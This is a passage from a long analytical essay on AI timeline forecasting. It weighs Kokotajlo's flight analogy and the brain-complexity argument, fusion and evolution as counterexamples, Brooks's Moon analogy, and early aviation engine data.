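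The other example is high-level programming languages, whose programs a computer has to translate before it can run them. Critics pointed out that translated programs ran more slowly and took up more memory than programs written by hand, so the same job needed a bigger computer. Wilkes granted that these arguments were valid but observed that they had "not proved decisive". Computers improved, and people preferred to use more of the machine's time and less of their own. In both examples a plentiful resource replaced ingenuity that had once seemed essential, though neither involves copying an animal.

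Extra computation barely helps with some problems. Campaigne gave the example of chess, for which he quoted a figure of 10<sup>120</sup> positions. If only a millionth of them mattered and a machine could examine a million every second, it would still need 3 × 10<sup>100</sup> years. A good idea can help far more. Suppose a problem has six unknowns with forty possible values each. A blind search has 40<sup>6</sup> combinations to try, about four billion. Finding an intermediate goal that settles three of the unknowns before the other three reduces the number to 2 × 40<sup>3</sup> = 128,000. That makes the search 32,000 times smaller, which is equivalent to about fifteen doublings in computer speed.

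How far computation can replace an idea depends on how quickly the search grows without that idea. Fifteen doublings are feasible, given time, but a search lasting 10<sup>100</sup> years is not. People can also be wrong about which search a task requires. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 examined only a vanishingly small share of the possible positions. To win, it needed both speed and rules for judging which positions looked promising.

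For neural networks, Kokotajlo relies on evidence that bigger ones work better. If a network at the human-lifetime milestone disappoints, he proposes making it ten times bigger and training it ten times longer, and doing the same again if that fails. Each retry takes about a hundred times as much computation, which is between six and seven doublings. If the available computation doubled every year, a retry would be possible every six or seven years. Three failures in a row would then take up about two decades, so Shorty's forecast depends on one of the early attempts succeeding.

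The target may also be broader than human-level AI. Kokotajlo notes that very powerful research tools could transform the world, as could an autonomous system that is worse than people at some things but vastly better at others. The more kinds of system that could have this effect, the more likely engineers are to find one.

### Why evolution would build an intricate brain anyway

For five reasons, Kokotajlo thinks human brains would look the same even if a fairly simple network, ten times the size of a human brain and trained ten times as long, were enough for transformative AI.

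1. **Living things are hard to understand even where a simple machine will do.** The Wrights' contemporaries could not explain soaring birds. Kokotajlo guessed that some mysteries had outlived the invention of the aeroplane, looked it up, and found a history of flapping aircraft in which a comprehensive theory of flapping was still an outstanding problem.
2. **A bigger brain costs too much.** Besides the trouble at birth, it would make its owner less mobile, and a brain ten times as hungry would nearly triple the energy that the whole body needs at rest. Instincts and specialised circuits get the same abilities out of a smaller brain.
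3. **Experience is dangerous to collect.** An animal that needed a childhood ten times as long would have many more chances to be eaten or have an accident before it bred. It is safer to be born with some of the behaviour already in place.
4. **Evolution gets its clever optimisations almost free.** Millions of individuals breed over millions of generations in any case, and the search through possible brain layouts is a by-product. An engineer has to pay for every trial.
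5. **A capable brain without instincts would want the wrong things.** An animal could be brilliant and leave no offspring. Kokotajlo suggests that perhaps most of the brain's complexity serves to point its abilities toward reproduction, which he calls alignment, and does not supply the abilities themselves.

The points about energy and childhood are the most solid, because the burdens are large and easy to see. But they cannot be the whole explanation. A big enough animal can support a big brain, and a sperm whale's weighs around eight kilograms, roughly six times as much as a person's. Yet whale brains are not simple. This fits the rest of the list, since a whale also needs instincts and inherits its ancestors' optimisations. The whale also shows that size alone does not bring human abilities, at least in a brain that evolved to control a whale.

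The suggestion about motives is the most speculative, and Kokotajlo qualifies it with "perhaps". If it is right, an engineer can leave out much of the brain's wiring without losing any ability. A useful machine still needs goals, though, and the engineer will have to supply them without the instincts that took so long to evolve.

None of the five reasons shows that the large, simple network would work, which Kokotajlo supposes only for the sake of argument.

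### What a critic has to show

Kokotajlo thinks an argument that starts from a property of the brain can succeed, but only if the critic also shows that transformative AI probably needs the property and that engineers will not work it out soon after they have large enough networks and enough training time. The second premise is hard to establish because engineers can search as evolution did but much more efficiently, enlarge the network further to make the problem easier, and use their own ingenuity along with hints from biology.

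Aviation shows two ways such an argument can fail. Kokotajlo suspects that in 1895 somebody could have argued plausibly that aeroplanes were a long way off because birds were so energy-efficient, or because they controlled their flight so well. Both arguments would have been wrong, because aeroplanes turned out not to need a bird's efficiency, and although they did need control, achieving it was not hard enough to delay them for long.

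An argument from birds could also have passed the test. In 1800 a pessimist might have pointed out that no engine came close to bird muscle in power for its weight. A flying machine did need a light source of power, and engineers didn't have a good enough one for about another century. The test therefore allows for real obstacles, but it can't identify them in advance. That requires judging whether a property is necessary and how long it will take to find, which is the main task in forecasting. Kokotajlo thinks the brain's data efficiency can support a good argument of this kind, though it had not yet persuaded him.

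It is fair to place this burden of proof on anyone who cites the brain's complexity as evidence that AI is far off. But someone might expect a long wait for other reasons, such as slow past progress in AI, and that person does not need to prove anything about brains.

Rapaport raises a similar objection to Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that human-level AI is impossible. Their argument also assumes that the only way to build it is to emulate the human brain in software. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, in which a machine follows the same procedure as the brain, from simulation, in which it produces the same results by any procedure. He argues that AI needs only simulation, and that the results need only fall somewhere within the range of human ability. He also argues that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that known mathematics cannot model the brain, not that no mathematics ever could. He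 compares their case to an argument that people cannot reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

This is a good answer to a claim of impossibility, but it does not help much in predicting dates. In 2024, Rapaport did not think large language models were close. He thought they lacked a real ability to remember, reason and plan, and he wanted to combine them with older AI methods based on explicit rules. So a person can agree that engineers need not copy the brain and still expect them to need a good deal of new insight into how to design a working system, which more power, size or data does not supply.

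Kokotajlo calls design insight "special sauce" and considers the amount needed the biggest source of uncertainty about AI timelines. Shorty thinks the amount is small enough for engineers to supply in a few years. The opposite extreme is the view that engineers will need about as much as evolution put into the brain, and Longs's view is somewhere in between.

Flight gives Shorty only limited support. It is a single case, famous because it worked, and Kokotajlo himself calls it weak evidence that transformative AI will arrive at the human-lifetime milestone. He does not explain why size and training time should be the key variables or settle how to measure them, so the milestone might be further off than it appears. He also wants someone to study other attempts to build something with an obvious counterpart in nature, and he thinks that if flight proved typical of them, that would be strong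 evidence for short timelines.

### How far the odds move

Kokotajlo's central claim is that the brain's intricacy is "almost zero evidence" that transformative AI will be difficult to build. Bayes' rule gives a way to check how close to zero that evidence is. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measured.

Human-level AI is "easy" here if it arrives within a few years of ample computing power becoming available, and "hard" if it takes decades longer. If the brain is equally likely to be intricate in either case, then learning that it is intricate doesn't change the odds that AI is easy.

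The table shows how likely AI is to be hard for people who started with three different opinions. The probability of an intricate brain is held at 0.99 if AI is hard, while the probability if AI is easy starts at 0.99 and is lowered step by step.

| Chance of an intricate brain if AI is easy | Likelihood ratio | Started at 20% | Started at 50% | Started at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
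| 0.90 | 1.1 | 22% | 52% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 33% | 66% | 89% |
| 0.10 | 9.9 | 71% | 91% | 98% |

For the brain's complexity to raise someone's confidence that AI is hard from 50 to 91 per cent, they have to believe that if AI were easy, evolution would have produced a simple brain nine times out of ten. The costs of size, the dangers of a long childhood and the need for instincts all make that hard to believe. A 90 per cent chance that evolution would have produced a complex brain even if AI were easy is easier to defend, and it moves the odds very little.

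Finding a simple brain would have been much more informative. If the chance of an intricate brain is 0.99 when AI is hard and 0.90 when it is easy, the chance of a simple one is 0.01 when AI is hard and 0.10 when it is easy. Finding a simple brain would therefore have cut the probability that AI is hard from 50 per cent to 9. Neuroscientists instead found an intricate brain, which was likely whether AI is hard or easy, so the finding does little to decide between the two views.

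The two likelihoods could still differ for a reason that isn't covered by Kokotajlo's slogan. He imagines a simple network ten times the size of a brain. But AI might be even easier than that, and a simple network no larger than a brain might be enough. A brain built that way would need no more energy than existing brains and would fit through the birth canal, so its absence from nature is harder to explain.

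Suppose that, if AI is easy, there is a 30 per cent chance that a brain-sized simple network would do and a 70 per cent chance that only a larger one would. Put the chance that evolution would build an intricate brain anyway at 0.6 in the brain-sized case and 0.99 in the larger one. Then

P(intricate brain | easy) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.99 ≈ 0.87

The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.87 ≈ 1.13, which moves the person who began at 50 per cent to about 53. The bigger change is within the "easy" possibility, where the chance that a brain-sized network is enough falls from 30 per cent to 21. On these numbers, the brain's intricacy is a modest reason to think engineers will have to go past the human-lifetime milestone, but little reason to expect decades of extra waiting. The figure of 0.6 may be too low, since a shortage of experience and the need for instincts would affect a simple brain of any size.

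A list of a hundred strange features of the brain is scarcely better evidence for the pessimist than a list of five, because the features are not independent. If they were, ten features with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each would multiply the odds by 1.1<sup>10</sup> ≈ 2.6 and raise a probability of 50 per cent to 72 per cent. But natural selection tends to produce intricacy of every kind, so anyone who already knows about the dendrites should not be very surprised by the chemistry. After the first few features, each new one has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

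Evidence about what a particular feature does can move the odds much further. Suppose researchers found that no network, however large, could learn a skill that transformative AI needs without a certain feature of the brain. If this finding had a probability of 0.6 if AI is hard and 0.2 if it is easy, it would triple the odds that AI is hard, and someone who had put the chance at 50 per cent would raise it to 75. If a plain network instead learned the skill without the feature, and that result had a probability of 0.2 if AI is hard and 0.6 if it is easy, the same person would lower the chance from 50 per cent to 25.

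## The case that flight is the wrong comparison

Some critics accept everything Kokotajlo wrote about birds but still reject the lesson for AI. They think flight was an unusually favourable case, and that engineers may not be able to ignore the brain's intricacy as they ignored most of a bird's.

One argument against the comparison is that flight rests on simple physics. A few equations connect an aeroplane's weight, wing area, speed and engine power. An engineer who knows them can work out which of a bird's features matter and leave out the rest. Nobody has equations like that for intelligence. It may consist of many specialised mechanisms and a lot of inborn knowledge, in which case a machine will need that complexity too.

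Flight is also easier to judge than intelligence, because anyone watching can see whether a machine flies. Inventors learned within seconds whether a design worked, and could change it and try again. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks calls the criteria for general intelligence in a machine "murky". Without a clear test, engineers may leave out a feature of the brain and discover only years later that they needed it.

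### Nuclear fusion

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay asked for an example that would teach the opposite lesson, and rewrote the Shorty and Longs dialogue to be about fusion power, which comes from joining light atomic nuclei. Longs says that stars are the only known example of sustained fusion, so sustaining it in anything smaller than the Sun will be difficult and full of surprises. Shorty answers that the key variables are temperature, pressure and control of the plasma, the electrically charged gas in which fusion happens. Shorty says that a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that holds plasma in a magnetic field, should be enough, and that engineers just need better magnets if the plasma gets out of control.

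Researchers have been building tokamaks since the 1950s, but no fusion plant supplies electricity yet. Although nature provided a working example and physicists knew the key variables, Longs was still right about the date.

Kokotajlo conceded that fusion might be a counterexample. He wasn't sure, but he thought AI was more like flight, because more computation makes a capable AI system easier to design, just as more engine power makes an aeroplane easier to control. He guessed that extra temperature and pressure don't make a plasma easier to control, which would explain why people had matched the Sun's temperature and pressure without getting a power plant.

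Another reader, who followed the fusion start-ups, thought Kokotajlo had fusion wrong, because even a perfectly controlled ounce of the Sun would produce very little energy. It takes about half a tonne of matter at the Sun's centre to produce one watt. The Sun is bright because it is enormous. A power plant has far less material, so it has to get far more power from each kilogram, which takes a temperature roughly ten times higher. Kokotajlo was also mistaken about pressure, at least for tokamaks. Their plasma is at a few atmospheres, compared with about 250 billion at the centre of the Sun.

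Physicists track progress with the product of the plasma's density n, its temperature T, and the time τ for which it holds its heat. With the usual fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, the plasma keeps itself hot when roughly

n × T × τ ≥ 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> keV·s/m<sup>3</sup>

where 1 keV is about 12 million degrees. Pressure is proportional to n × T, so Shorty's key variables were nearly right and lacked only the time. Magnets matter because the pressure a magnetic field can hold grows with the square of its strength, and fusion power grows roughly with the square of the pressure. Doubling the field gives about sixteen times the power from the same volume. The reader therefore put a lot of weight on new superconducting magnets, and expected control of the plasma to look like a secondary difficulty in retrospect, as wing shape did for flight.

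Kokotajlo deferred to the reader and concluded that fusion was not a counterexample to Shorty after all. If engineers haven't yet reached the conditions necessary for fusion power, its absence doesn't count against Shorty.

That is a fair reply, but it creates a problem for Shorty's argument. Shorty used the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle as the milestone for flight. If someone had used the Sun's temperature as the milestone for fusion power, experimenters would have passed it in the 1970s, yet there is still no fusion power plant. Matching nature is a good milestone only if the machine needs about as much of the measured quantity as the natural example does. Birds and aeroplanes both have to hold up their weight in the same air, but a reactor has to be much hotter than the Sun because it can't be as big. Similarly, a neural network that starts without a brain's inborn wiring may need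 far more training than a person gets in a lifetime.

In 2026 the necessary conditions look closer. Shankland (2026) reports in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that only one machine has achieved net fusion energy, meaning that the fusion released more energy than went into the fuel. That machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, got 3.15 megajoules from a pellet in December 2022 after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Shankland writes for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which expects its own machine, SPARC, to be next. According to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026), the Canadian company General Fusion announced in October that its plasma had passed 1 keV, which is slightly cooler than the centre of the Sun.

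*Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the fusion industry has raised $14.2 billion since 2021, though the technology remains unproven at commercial scale. About 70 per cent of fusion firms expect commercial electricity by the 2030s, according to *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Banks, 2026). Helion Energy plans to supply Microsoft by 2028, according to *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (TechSpot, 2026). Fusion will look much like flight if power plants follow within a few years of machines like SPARC, but it will be an excellent example for Longs if the plants take several more decades.

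The reader thought microscopic robots that do useful work and build copies of themselves, as living cells do, were a better counterexample than fusion. Suppose a company has a printer that can place every atom exactly, a thousand attempts, and no good idea of how such a robot would work. The printer would help its researchers test ideas, but it's hard to see how any amount of printing could replace the ideas. Flight was different because engines let inventors test designs, and better engines also let worse designs fly.

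Kokotajlo replied that AI differs from robot-building because AI systems run on computers, where engineers can test many of their abilities without making anything physical. More computation therefore means more trials. The reader answered that trials use up computation. If engineers have just enough to train one brain-sized network for a human lifetime, trying a billion designs leaves each with a billionth of that. With a thousand times as much computation, they can try a thousand full-sized networks. If one of those works, either scale had already made up for most of the missing design insight or little was missing to begin with. Kokotajlo agreed. On this account, searching with computation helps engineers who are already nearly right. The reader thought AI researchers were, and expected transformative AI fairly soon.

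### Flight evolved four times

Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved flight separately, while human-level intelligence appeared once. Another commenter inferred that flight is relatively easy, and that comparing intelligence with it makes intelligence look easier than it is. The roboticist Hans Moravec, by contrast, argued that the several examples of intelligence in nature should make engineers confident, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible (quoted in Shulman and Bostrom, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, 2012).

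Flight evolved separately four times, which is good evidence that natural selection produces it fairly readily. The evidence is also unbiased, because people do not descend from any of the fliers and would be here to observe the result even if flight had never evolved.

The origin of human-level intelligence is different, because only its descendants can ask about it. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. Either most planets with life produce human-level intelligence, or only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> does. In both cases, all who look into their own planet's past will find that intelligence evolved there. Among observers, then,

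P(intelligence evolved here | easy) = P(intelligence evolved here | hard) = 1

and the observation favours neither possibility. Compare echolocation, which human ancestors did not need. If it evolves on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets like Earth, and both seemed equally likely beforehand, finding it here makes the higher figure a hundred times as likely as the lower.

Philosophers disagree about how to handle this bias. The reasoning above uses the self-sampling assumption, which treats each observer as randomly drawn from all observers. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, that your own existence is a reason to favour theories with more observers. If intelligence is easy to evolve, about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many planets have observers, so this second assumption makes it almost certain that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, almost regardless of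 what biologists find. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will object to settling a factual question this way, so they also examine what the history of life shows without the self-indication assumption.

The fact that human-level intelligence appeared *only* once is weak evidence too. People have spread over the planet and driven many species extinct, including, on Shulman and Bostrom's account, all the other hominids. If intelligent species usually do this, the first one on any planet will be alone even if intelligence evolves easily there.

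Lesser kinds of intelligence are more informative, since nothing required them to evolve outside the human line. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows make tools as well, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So there was probably no very hard step between early nervous systems and animals like these. In slides on the same subject, Shulman gives three ways to read this:

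- Human-level intelligence is relatively easy to evolve too.
- There is a hard step between a crow, chimpanzee or octopus and a person.
- The common ancestor happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to build on, and observers exist only where that happened.

Judging by the timing of evolution, human intelligence also probably did not depend on hundreds of "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets that complete n such steps in time, the steps tend to be spread evenly over the habitable period, even if some were far harder than others. The chance that such a planet finishes within the first t years of a habitable period of T years is (t/T)<sup>n</sup>. Earth took about 4.5 billion years and may have had 1.1 billion left, so t/T is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, 21 per cent of successful planets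 would finish as early as Earth did. With a hundred, about two in ten billion would. Human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only six million years ago, about a thousandth of the habitable period, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since then.

There could still be a rare step somewhere, perhaps in the origin of nervous systems, which evolved only once. But a step that is hard for natural selection may not be hard for engineers, who easily build wheels even though evolution has almost never produced one. High intelligence may also be rare because its benefits to an animal seldom outweigh the drawbacks of a big brain.

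A trait that evolves easily can also take a long time to engineer. Flight evolved four times, but people didn't build a working powered airplane until 1903. Repeating evolution's search on computers would be hopeless without large shortcuts. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10<sup>25</sup> neurons between them. Simulating a neuron very simply takes about 1,000 FLOP, or arithmetic operations, per second, and simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running 10<sup>9</sup> times faster. That would require 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP per second, while the fastest supercomputer when they wrote reached 10<sup>16</sup>. Engineers could skip much of this computation, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would reduce it by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>.

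### Human-level intelligence on the Moon

Brooks, who built humanoid robots at MIT and co-founded a company that makes household cleaning robots, complained in 2018 that people kept putting flight analogies to him. Some told him that AI need not imitate people because aeroplanes do not imitate birds. He largely agreed, but wrote that birds had influenced the Wrights, that people still can't fly up and perch in a tree, and that "a little more bird would not be all bad." Others reminded him that Lord Kelvin had dismissed flying machines less than a decade before the Wrights flew. Brooks replied that inventors in Kelvin's day lacked only control, whereas AI lacked at least a hundred things of that kind.

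In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, Brooks compares human-level AI with gravitational wave detection and controlled fusion. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. Controlled fusion, Brooks wrote, "has been forty years away for well over sixty years". He suspected that human-level AI was more complex than either and would take hundreds of years.

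In December 2020, Brooks made his own flight analogy in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. He compares AI research from 1956 onward to getting people into the air in balloons, tethered kites and gliders. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, then supplied the equivalent of an engine with a good enough power-to-weight ratio for powered flight. He expected the results to transform economies and ordinary life, as aeroplanes did, usually with a human pilot still on board. But he places human-level intelligence on the Moon, and no improvement to an aeroplane will get it there, because leaving the atmosphere takes rockets, which work on different principles.

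Brooks also argues that nobody knows what human-level intelligence requires, just as nobody two hundred years ago could have known whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon. If Earth had the same density and twice the diameter, Brooks observes, gravity at its surface would be twice as strong, and chemical rockets might not be able to put people into orbit. According to the rocket equation, a rocket must weigh e<sup>v/u</sup> times as much with fuel as without to reach speed v with exhaust that leaves at speed u. Orbital speed is proportional to a planet's diameter if density stays the same. With exhaust at 4 kilometres per second, and ignoring air resistance and other losses, the weight ratio is about 7 for Earth, 52 for a planet twice as wide and 2,700 for one four times as wide.

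Brooks's Moon analogy illustrates well how far off a forecast can be when it depends on an unknown quantity, but it is not evidence that the quantity is large. Brooks admits that he "started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works". He put human-level intelligence on the Moon because he already thought it was out of reach of current methods. An optimist could put it on the far side of the Atlantic, which aeroplanes reached once they improved. If nobody knows what the technology will look like, it is also hard to see how Brooks can be sure that it won't be an improved version of current methods.

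A reader of his essay also objected that, unlike the space between Earth and the Moon, the gap between current AI and a human mind has room for plenty of useful systems, each of which may teach researchers something. The reader preferred a comparison with chemistry. People once thought organic molecules required a vital force, and then chemists learned to make more and more complicated ones.

Brooks has not softened much since. He reviews his forecasts every January, and in the latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that his 2018 predictions had held up pretty well and had, if anything, been a little too optimistic. He expects no AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people's existence as a six-year-old does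 before 2050. He credited AI coding assistants with real progress in a field he considered important but narrow. He thought that more training would not necessarily improve language models in general, and that the useful work was in building mechanisms to keep them under control.

All three of the long-range predictions were still open in Brooks's mid-year update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. In August he added a general reason for patience in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, arguing that new research ideas take ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. By his count, neural networks took about sixty years. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, he replied that there was "no reason to assume that this time is different".

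His caution about robots has served him well. But a prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year is correct even if it never happens, and many of his AI predictions concern machines that move around homes and handle objects. Kokotajlo's forecast is about AI's effect on the world, and an AI system could transform research and office work without being able to climb stairs.

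Language models are also hard to fit to the Moon analogy. In 2018 Brooks predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he now counts language models as that thing. Yet he says they use the same sort of networks, with many more layers. They needed a new design, which researchers published in 2017, but it was a design for deep networks. In terms of his analogy, engineers built a better aeroplane and reached a place he had expected to require a new kind of vehicle.

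### Which objections concern the brain's complexity

Several of these objections deny only that flight shows when AI will arrive. The delay in fusion power is a reason to distrust Shorty's milestone, but it doesn't support the brain-complexity argument, because the Sun is far simpler than a bird and nobody blames its complexity for the delay. Brooks's Moon analogy doesn't support that argument either, since he grants that AI may not need to work much like a person and bases his long forecast on missing ideas. The lack of a clear test for intelligence makes progress hard to judge, but it doesn't show that a machine needs any particular feature of the brain. Someone could accept all of these objections and still agree with Kokotajlo that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence about when AI will arrive.

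Repeated evolution is a less clear case. If human-level intelligence depended on a very lucky evolutionary step, engineers might have trouble finding what that step produced. But a simple design can also be hard to find, so this difficulty would not show that the brain's complexity matters.

The claim that intelligence has no simple theory most directly challenges the view that the brain's complexity is irrelevant. If intelligence is a collection of specialised mechanisms, engineers will have to supply those mechanisms or find substitutes, and the number of mechanisms affects how long that takes. Self-copying robots would be a precedent for this if they turned out to need most of a cell's machinery.

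The reader who discussed fusion with Kokotajlo thought most pessimists had this in mind. In the reader's view, they suspect that intelligence relies on a lot of specialised machinery and built-in knowledge, and they rarely want a more exact wiring diagram of the brain. Kokotajlo answered that the brain's complexity alone does not support that suspicion, which the reader had already granted. The reader's evidence was that GPT-3, the large language model of the day, lacked some of the abilities expected of a general intelligence, and that making such models bigger did not seem to be supplying them right away.

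## Whether engines or control held back powered flight

Kokotajlo's support for Shorty depends on the historical claim that people flew once engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. An anonymous subscriber to Scientific American proposed a similar ratio as a test fifty years before the Wrights flew, in *Flying*, a letter in the issue of 28 May 1853. The subscriber asked naturalists to measure the power birds use to fly and compare it with their weight. Inventors could then calculate the same ratio for a proposed machine before building it. If the ratio was lower than a bird's, the subscriber wrote, the machine "must inevitably fail to sustain itself in the air". The subscriber hoped this test would end many baseless projects. The editor approved, but added that a machine also has to keep its power up, as a bird does with food.

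The letter is good evidence that a person could identify a key variable for flight long before anyone flew. But the subscriber treated the ratio as a minimum, and did not claim that a machine with enough power would fly or guess when engines would be good enough. Kokotajlo's claim is stronger, because he uses the ratio to date the invention.

### Kokotajlo's graph

Kokotajlo began his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk with only a hunch that power-to-weight ratio was the key factor. Halfway through the first draft, he looked up the Wright Flyer's engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, who collected figures for other engines, focusing on those from before 1910. The resulting graph shows the engines' ratios rising over time and reaching the level of bird muscle at about the time people first flew.

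Kokotajlo counts this as two successful predictions, one about the Flyer's engine and one about the trend. They provide some evidence, because the data could have proved him wrong. But he already knew when people first flew, which a real Shorty in the 1800s would not have.

Kokotajlo also admits several gaps in the data. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines, though Kokotajlo thinks the sources would probably have mentioned any that were far ahead of their time. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, and he guesses that the engine makes up only about half of that. The bar for birds comes from a single species.

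Introducing the lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), the American engineer Octave Chanute recalled that fifteen years earlier a locomotive had weighed 200 pounds per horsepower. Muscle gives about 200 watts per kilogram (Anders, 2000, *Biomimetic Flow Control*), or about one horsepower for every eight pounds. A locomotive's weight includes more than its engine, but even if the engine was only half of it, the engine would still have weighed about twelve times as much as muscle of the same power.

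The bar for birds is more of a problem, because muscle power depends on how hard the bird is working. In 1894 Chanute estimated that a bird's flight muscles weigh about 20 pounds per horsepower in ordinary flight, but only five or six during the brief effort of rising. The lightest engine he had found in 1890 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. By 1894 the best steam engines had passed both the 20-pound figure and Anders's figure of eight pounds, but no engine reached five pounds until the one Langley used in 1903. So engines matched bird muscle between the early 1890s and 1903, depending on which figure for birds is used. Kokotajlo says that doubling or halving the figure for birds would leave the graph looking much the same. That may be true of a graph covering a long period, but such a change can move the milestone by several years.

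A friend had told Kokotajlo that the Wrights were the first to achieve powered flight because they studied birds and experimented quickly. Kokotajlo concluded from the graph of engines that insight and experiment determined who invented powered flight, but not in which decade. The graph can't establish this by itself, because it leaves out everything else people were learning in the same years.

### What the experimenters thought was missing

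Chanute had collected reports of flying experiments from all over the world, and in 1894 he divided the problem of flight into ten parts, from air resistance to landing safely anywhere. He agreed with the common view that the engine had been the most important and difficult part. But steam engines had improved so much since 1890 that he thought they were now light enough for a start. The Australian experimenter Lawrence Hargrave had built one that weighed 10.7 pounds per horsepower, and the inventor Hiram Maxim had one that weighed eight. Chanute therefore moved equilibrium to the top of the list of problems still to solve. He wrote that lack of it had caused almost every failure in practical experiments.

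But he was too optimistic about power. He calculated that an aeroplane could hold up 100 pounds per horsepower and that the engine could make up half its weight, so an engine weighing 50 pounds per horsepower might be light enough. By that standard, the engines of 1890 were nearly good enough. The Wright Flyer held up only about 62 pounds per horsepower, and its engine made up less than a quarter of its weight.

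In his 1901 lecture, Wilbur Wright agreed with Chanute about balance. He divided the difficulties of flight into those of the wings, the engine and propellers, and balancing and steering in the air. He thought people had already solved the first two to some extent. When they could balance and steer as well, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

He supported his view of engines with figures. From the distance his glider travelled as it descended, he calculated that its air resistance at 24 miles per hour was 40 pounds, which takes between two and three horsepower to overcome. Because an engine would add weight, he allowed for one that produced six horsepower and weighed 100 pounds, or about 17 pounds per horsepower. Several builders had already made engines that weighed nine pounds per horsepower, so by his estimate engines in 1901 produced nearly twice as much power for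 their weight as flight required.

Balancing was difficult because the lift on a wing acts as if through one point, the centre of pressure, which has to stay in line with the centre of gravity. The centre of pressure moves whenever the wing meets the air at a different angle, and gusts change that angle constantly. Otto Lilienthal kept the two centres in line by swinging his body under his glider. He made some two thousand glides this way, though the Wrights estimated that they added up to only about five hours in the air over five years. He died after a fall in 1896.

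In *The Wright Brothers Aeroplane* (Wright and Wright, 1908), the brothers explained why they gave up Lilienthal's method of balancing by shifting the pilot's weight. A pilot can move only a limited weight a limited distance, while the forces that upset a machine grow with wing size and wind speed. The Wrights instead twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. The wind that disturbed the balance then also supplied the force to restore it, and that force grew with the disturbance. A movable surface in front controlled climbing and diving. After some dangerous trials with a fixed rear fin, the brothers replaced it with a rudder that moved with the twist of the wings.

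Wilbur had underestimated the other problems, though. His 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift that the published tables led him to expect, so the brothers made their own wind-tunnel measurements. They had also hoped to borrow a propeller theory from marine engineers, but the engineers had only rules of thumb, and it took the brothers months of argument to work out a theory themselves. So in 1901 the Wrights lacked reliable data on wings and a way to calculate a propeller, as well as control. All of this is design insight that a better engine could not have given them.

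### Three machines

Maxim, Langley and the Wrights each built a full-size machine with an engine that was light for its day. Maxim ran his along a railway track in England in 1894, with guard rails to stop it rising too far. Langley's assistant Charles Manly tried to fly Langley's Aerodrome A from a houseboat on the Potomac in October and December 1903. The Wrights flew theirs on 17 December 1903.

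| | Engine power | Engine weight | Pounds per horsepower | Watts per kilogram | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim, 1894 | 300 hp | about 2,400 lb | 8 | about 200 | Lifted off its track but could not balance or steer |
| Langley, 1903 | 52.4 hp | 124 lb | 2.4 | about 700 | Fell into the river twice |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | about 12 hp | 140–180 lb | 12–15 | 110–140 | Made four flights, the longest 59 seconds |
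| Bird muscle, for comparison | | | about 8 | about 200 | |

The figures for Maxim come from Chanute in 1894, with the engine's weight calculated from its power and ratio. For Langley, *Langley Aerodrome A* gives the power and *Manned Flight Attempts* gives the weight. These figures agree with the ratio in a museum caption on Google Arts & Culture, which describes the engine as the best in the world by this measure until 1906. The weight of 124 pounds may leave out the radiator and other accessories, but even if they doubled it, the ratio would still be more than twice as good as the Wrights'. The engine designer Leonard Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*, gives a range of weights for the Flyer's engine because people did not always count the same parts. The figure for its power in flight comes from a later test in which Orville Wright turned the same propellers with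 another engine.

By Anders's figure for muscle, Maxim's engine matched birds in power-to-weight ratio nine years before the first powered flight, and Langley's had more than three times the ratio of a bird. The Wright brothers' engine, which powered that first flight, had a lower ratio than muscle.

The subscriber of 1853 had proposed comparing the whole machine with the whole bird. Flight muscle makes up about a fifth of a bird, so on Anders's figures a bird has about 40 watts per kilogram of body weight. Maxim's machine had about 62, using the weight of 8,000 pounds that Wilbur Wright quoted, and Langley's had about 115. The Flyer, the only one of the three that flew, had about 26 and was the only one that failed the subscriber's test.

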